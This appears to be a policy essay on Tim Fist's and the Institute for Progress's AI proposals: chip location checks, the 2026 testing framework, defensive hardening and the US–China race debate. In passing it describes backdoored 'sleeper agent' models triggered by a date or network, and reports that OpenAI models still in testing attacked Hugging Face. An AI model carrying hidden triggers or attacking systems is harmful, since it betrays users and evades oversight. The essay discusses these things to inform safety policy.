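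A chip could also sign a record of the software it is running or of how much computation it has done. In principle, an operator could then prove that a cluster had not carried out a training run above some limit, without revealing the model or the data.

In its March 2025 submission, IFP suggested a way to give chipmakers a commercial reason to add such features. A licence exception at the time let companies in most countries import up to 1,700 advanced chips each, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000. IFP proposed a much lower limit for countries where smuggling is common, but would keep the limit at 1,700 for chips with features such as geolocation.

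Fist acknowledged to Congress that current security features are vulnerable to physical attacks and to "side channels", such as electromagnetic emissions that reveal a chip's secrets. Someone who extracted the key could make another computer answer the location check in the chip's place. The IFP submission adds that "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is processing them, was available for a rack of Nvidia servers but not yet robust enough for a whole cluster. So these checks would probably catch a careless smuggler more reliably than they would catch a government that has the chips in its own laboratory.

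In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, raised other objections to built-in controls, writing that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. IFP had ruled out both five months earlier, but its list of possible future features includes "offline licensing" to enforce restrictions on who uses a chip and where. Customers may see little difference between a kill switch and a chip that stops working when its licence lapses. Location checks are easier to defend, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers can choose to install.

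As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips within six months of enactment. It would also require sellers to report credible signs of diversion to the Commerce Department.

### The federal testing framework of 2026

Events in June 2026 tested the claim about oversight. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that set up a voluntary framework for government testing of advanced models before release. Companies that take part give the government access for up to 30 days, down from a proposed 90, according to GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or prior approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes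 AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Formally, then, a developer whose clusters are all in Texas could decline to take part.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The title of Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", describes the result as a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

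So Washington can quickly stop an American company from offering a model. But it did this with export law, which applies to American technology abroad as well as at home. The law would probably have covered Anthropic's models even if the company had trained them in the Gulf. Location would matter more if officials wanted to inspect a data centre or seize its machines.

An export order also comes late, after a model is finished. It can take the model off the market, but officials still depend largely on developers to volunteer information about what they are training. Biden's lease terms would have covered only federal sites, but they were public, so a company could read them before signing. Under the 2026 arrangement, the government has acted more forcefully, but developers know less about what they must do to avoid such action.

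## Whether American leadership makes AI safer

Export controls and secure data centres can allow more time for safety work, but they make AI safer only if somebody does that work. Fist has been fairly specific about what it should be.

### What Fist wants the lead for

In his April 2025 testimony, Fist called for a "Human Genome Project" for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. One reason was the risk of hidden backdoors. Anthropic researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a trigger, such as a certain date or signs that they are running on an American organisation's network. Fist said there was no good way to detect backdoors, and people had already downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 12 million times. Interpretability research might help find and disable them. He suggested paying for the research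 partly from the defence budget, through prizes and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy any solution that meets its criteria.

Technical research on misuse and misalignment made up only about 2% of AI papers in 2025 and received roughly $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Progress essay *Preparing for Launch*. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation have since started a programme to support work that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial use, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). The programme covers interpretability, methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a listing for contractors, gives the funding as $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. The Human Genome Project cost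 roughly $3 billion, equal to a thousand of the largest grants.

A government can fund interpretability research whether or not its companies are ahead. A lead matters more for what Fist calls "pre-deployment hardening". Many safety proposals rely on testing a model before release. Fist considers this insufficient because another developer will soon publish a model with the same dangerous capability, and he wants the time before that happens to be used to strengthen defenses. If a company found that its unreleased model could break into software that earlier models could not, it would warn the government and the operators of critical infrastructure. It would then use the model to find and repair flaws in their code, including the open-source libraries that much of it depends on.

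Fist estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind at the time, which would have given defenders about that long before anyone could download a comparable Chinese model. They would need to find the flaws, write and test the repairs, and get thousands of organisations to install them. Hardening also depends on the model doing no damage in the meantime, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

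### Why software and biology need different strategies

Hardening is one form of defensive acceleration, which means trying to develop protective technologies before or alongside the dangers. The Institute for Progress essay takes the idea partly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The essay predicts that AI will advance fastest in fields where people can easily turn knowledge into data and quickly check and apply solutions.

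Software does well on all three counts. A model that can find a flaw can often help repair it, and a company can send the repair to millions of computers overnight. Fist and his co-authors therefore suggest that faster defence "may be sufficient" in areas like this. In parts of biology, the attacker has the advantage. AI might help a terrorist group design a highly transmissible virus, and although defenders could use AI to design a vaccine, they would still have to manufacture it and vaccinate people while the virus spread. Far-ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air would likewise have to be installed building by building. The co-authors therefore also want nonproliferation for some biological applications, mainly by getting sellers of custom DNA to screen the sequences ordered and verify their customers. These checks restrict a material that an attacker needs, and could work even if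 the AI model is freely available.

The contrast is a bit overstated. The essay itself warns that slow government procurement will delay the replacement of insecure code in critical infrastructure. A hospital gets little benefit from a quick repair if it takes a year to install the update.

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), the collection the essay introduces, includes seven security projects. One would use AI to rewrite open-source code so that a common class of memory errors cannot occur, and another would look for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in samples. By January 2026 the code-rewriting proposal's author had won grants to explore founding a nonprofit, according to IFP's call for further proposals, which Fist co-wrote. In the call, IFP also asks for more work on loss of control, including AI monitors that watch other AI systems for signs of trouble.

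### Licensing and the pause after GPT-4

Fist and his co-authors are less keen on restricting AI development directly. In their essay, they accept the criticism that licensing every model above a threshold of training compute is "brittle, top-down control". They also say that safety researchers have given too little attention to solutions that would still work once dangerous capabilities had spread.

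The essay doesn't explain why a threshold is brittle, but Fist's other work suggests a reason. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that just reaches the threshold today will take only a ninth as much compute in two years. If it falls tenfold a year, it will take a hundredth. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to license more and more ordinary companies. This is a good objection to relying on a fixed threshold for long, but a weaker one to using a threshold to get an early look at the most capable models, which only a few companies can build at first.

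The essay also argues that many proposals for reducing AI risk neglect the harm of stalled progress. A footnote gives the example of the temporary pause that some people called for after GPT-4. To illustrate this harm, the essay cites a list of medical technologies, including new malaria and tuberculosis vaccines, that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year.

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked for six months. If that had delayed every technology on the list by six months, 1.8 million more people would have died. The real number would surely have been far lower, because the essay attributes much of the delay in medicine to funding, regulation and missing data, and the letter would have left existing models in use. But 1.8 million is about 0.02% of the world's population, so even a pause that led to that many deaths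 would save lives on average if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.02 percentage points. Six months might not have reduced the risk at all, since developers could have kept buying chips and caught up afterwards.

### Does a race leave less time for safety?

Few published criticisms of this programme name Fist or IFP. Nvidia has attacked supporters of chip restrictions in general. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* describes a lobbying campaign that blamed a Republican proposal on "A.I. doomers", though that label hardly fits people who object to pauses. The objections below are to the wider position that the United States should stay ahead to make AI safe.

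Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race draws money and researchers away from safety, encourages secrecy, and leaves less time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They mainly argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra alignment work. Fist and his co-authors made an argument similar to Aschenbrenner's in 2026.

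Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without attacking first. They also think he assumes the American government would care about safety, whereas the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

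In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, China has a reason to sabotage the American project before it succeeds. China might hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare months for safety. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when developers would find it hardest to keep control.

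They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the first number in each pair is the column player's.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, that chance must be more than one in two. If it is worth more than 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever the other country does.

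So a lot depends on how much a lone winner gains, and therefore on how likely it is to control what it builds. In Katzke and Futerman's own hypothetical example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not, which Washington considers just as bad. The United States will then build it. Holding back makes sense only if an agreement lowers the risk of China building it to below 10%.

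Katzke and Futerman's argument does not fully apply to Fist. They say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and much of what Fist wants, such as better cyber-defence, fits that description. But the case for chip controls is strongest if AI will soon speed up its own development, and the more the case depends on that assumption, the more their argument applies to him.

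### Is China in the same race?

Another worry is that talk of a race will help to start one. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, notes that China's main national AI strategy doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute for a single project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build general intelligence, but they have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts the $650 billion that four American companies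 planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's $53 billion over three years. It describes China as more focused on efficiency, adoption and integration.

Fist also uses this language, telling Congress what the United States would need to do to "outmaneuver China in a race for AI superiority". There is some evidence that such language does harm. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and the effect of the language is hard to separate from that of the export controls, which had been in force since 2022.

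If the critics are right that China isn't racing, one of their other objections is weaker, because a country whose rival isn't racing can give up part of its lead to work on safety. Fist could say that his plan works in exactly this situation. The critics could answer that the United States then has less reason to hurry.

### How much safety rules cost

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander disputed a frequent claim by American opponents of AI regulation, that it would let China win. He used the Institute for Progress' chip figures to argue that the effect would be tiny. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which mostly require companies to test for catastrophic risks and disclose their safety policies. He guessed that the tests would cost a developer about $25 million, or 0.1% of the at least $25 billion needed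 to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1%, and he added another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits. A tenfold American advantage in compute would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. Losing 2% of its compute would therefore set the United States back by about three to six days.

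The calculation is correct, but its result depends on what the rules require. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such measures. If each raised costs by 10% and the increases compounded, training would cost 2.6 times as much and the delay would be five to ten months. Rules that make companies wait also delay them directly, however many chips they have. The federal testing framework, for instance, can take up to 30 days, though a company can presumably keep working on its next model during that time.

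The estimate is a good answer to people who say that disclosure laws will make the United States lose the race. It has little bearing on Aschenbrenner's idea of giving up months of a lead, which would be a much larger sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten also argues that some safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder.

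### Negotiating from ahead

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who follows China, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American efforts to hold China back risk a conflict and undermine progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Supporters of an American lead expect it to help negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies get ahead, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperated. Beyond safety, he hoped that authoritarian countries would become liberal democracies. Fist and his 2026 co-authors make the narrower claim that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage in talks about shared risks.

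Leverage might bring China into negotiations, but a safety agreement also has to convince each side that the other is complying. China would have little reason to sign if it expected the United States to keep its lead and use it for military superiority. Verification might ease that concern, but American threats would not. The Institute for Progress has called for proposals on how countries could credibly show that their AI doesn't threaten international security, including methods for verifying what a cluster is running. Critics of racing might find this part of the programme easiest to support.

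Several groups want such an agreement to slow AI down. Rendall and colleagues list the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026, among the calls for international restrictions or a moratorium. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That distinction looks doubtful because the companies that make the most advanced models also sell them to the public. Rendall and colleagues see a problem even with a verifiable treaty, because better algorithms will probably one day let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed where stricter agreements fail.

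Some measures need no agreement between the two countries. When an American company fixes a flaw in an open-source library, Chinese users can install the fix too. Either government can also tell its own DNA manufacturers to screen orders.

### Spending three months of a nine-month lead

Suppose an American company has a model that no Chinese developer will match for nine months. Its next model will be more dangerous. The company considers delaying it by three months to do alignment work and repair software. The table uses invented numbers to show the result under four assumptions.

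| Assumption | US lead afterwards | When the next model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else changes pace | 6 months | 3 months later |
| An American rival, one month behind, carries on | 8 months | 1 month later |
| China agrees to the same delay | 9 months | 3 months later |
| The push for a lead had already brought the model forward by a year | 6 months | 9 months earlier than without the push |

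Fist's argument fits the first row. The United States gives up a third of its lead, gets three months of safety work and is still ahead. Without the lead, the same delay would put China in front. Katzke and Futerman would aim for the third row, where the United States can delay without losing ground to China, provided each country can check on the other. Rendall and colleagues are worried about the fourth, where the United States still gets three months of safety work, but this makes up for only a quarter of the time already lost to the race.

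The first and fourth rows differ in where the lead came from. Export controls create one mainly by slowing China, which doesn't bring the dangerous model any closer, whereas building five-gigawatt clusters as fast as possible does. Fist wants both, but someone who thinks alignment mostly needs more time could reasonably support his chip controls and oppose his Special Compute Zones, unless the alternative was for the same companies to build just as quickly in the Gulf.

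The second row is a problem for Fist even if he is right about China. The United States has a nine-month lead, but the leading company is only one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If that company waits three months, it loses first place and delays the next model by only one month. A full three-month delay would require all the leading American companies to wait together. They could agree to this, if competition law allowed it, or the government could make them. But a government that can tell every leading developer when to start training has something close to the licensing power that Fist and his co-authors consider brittle.
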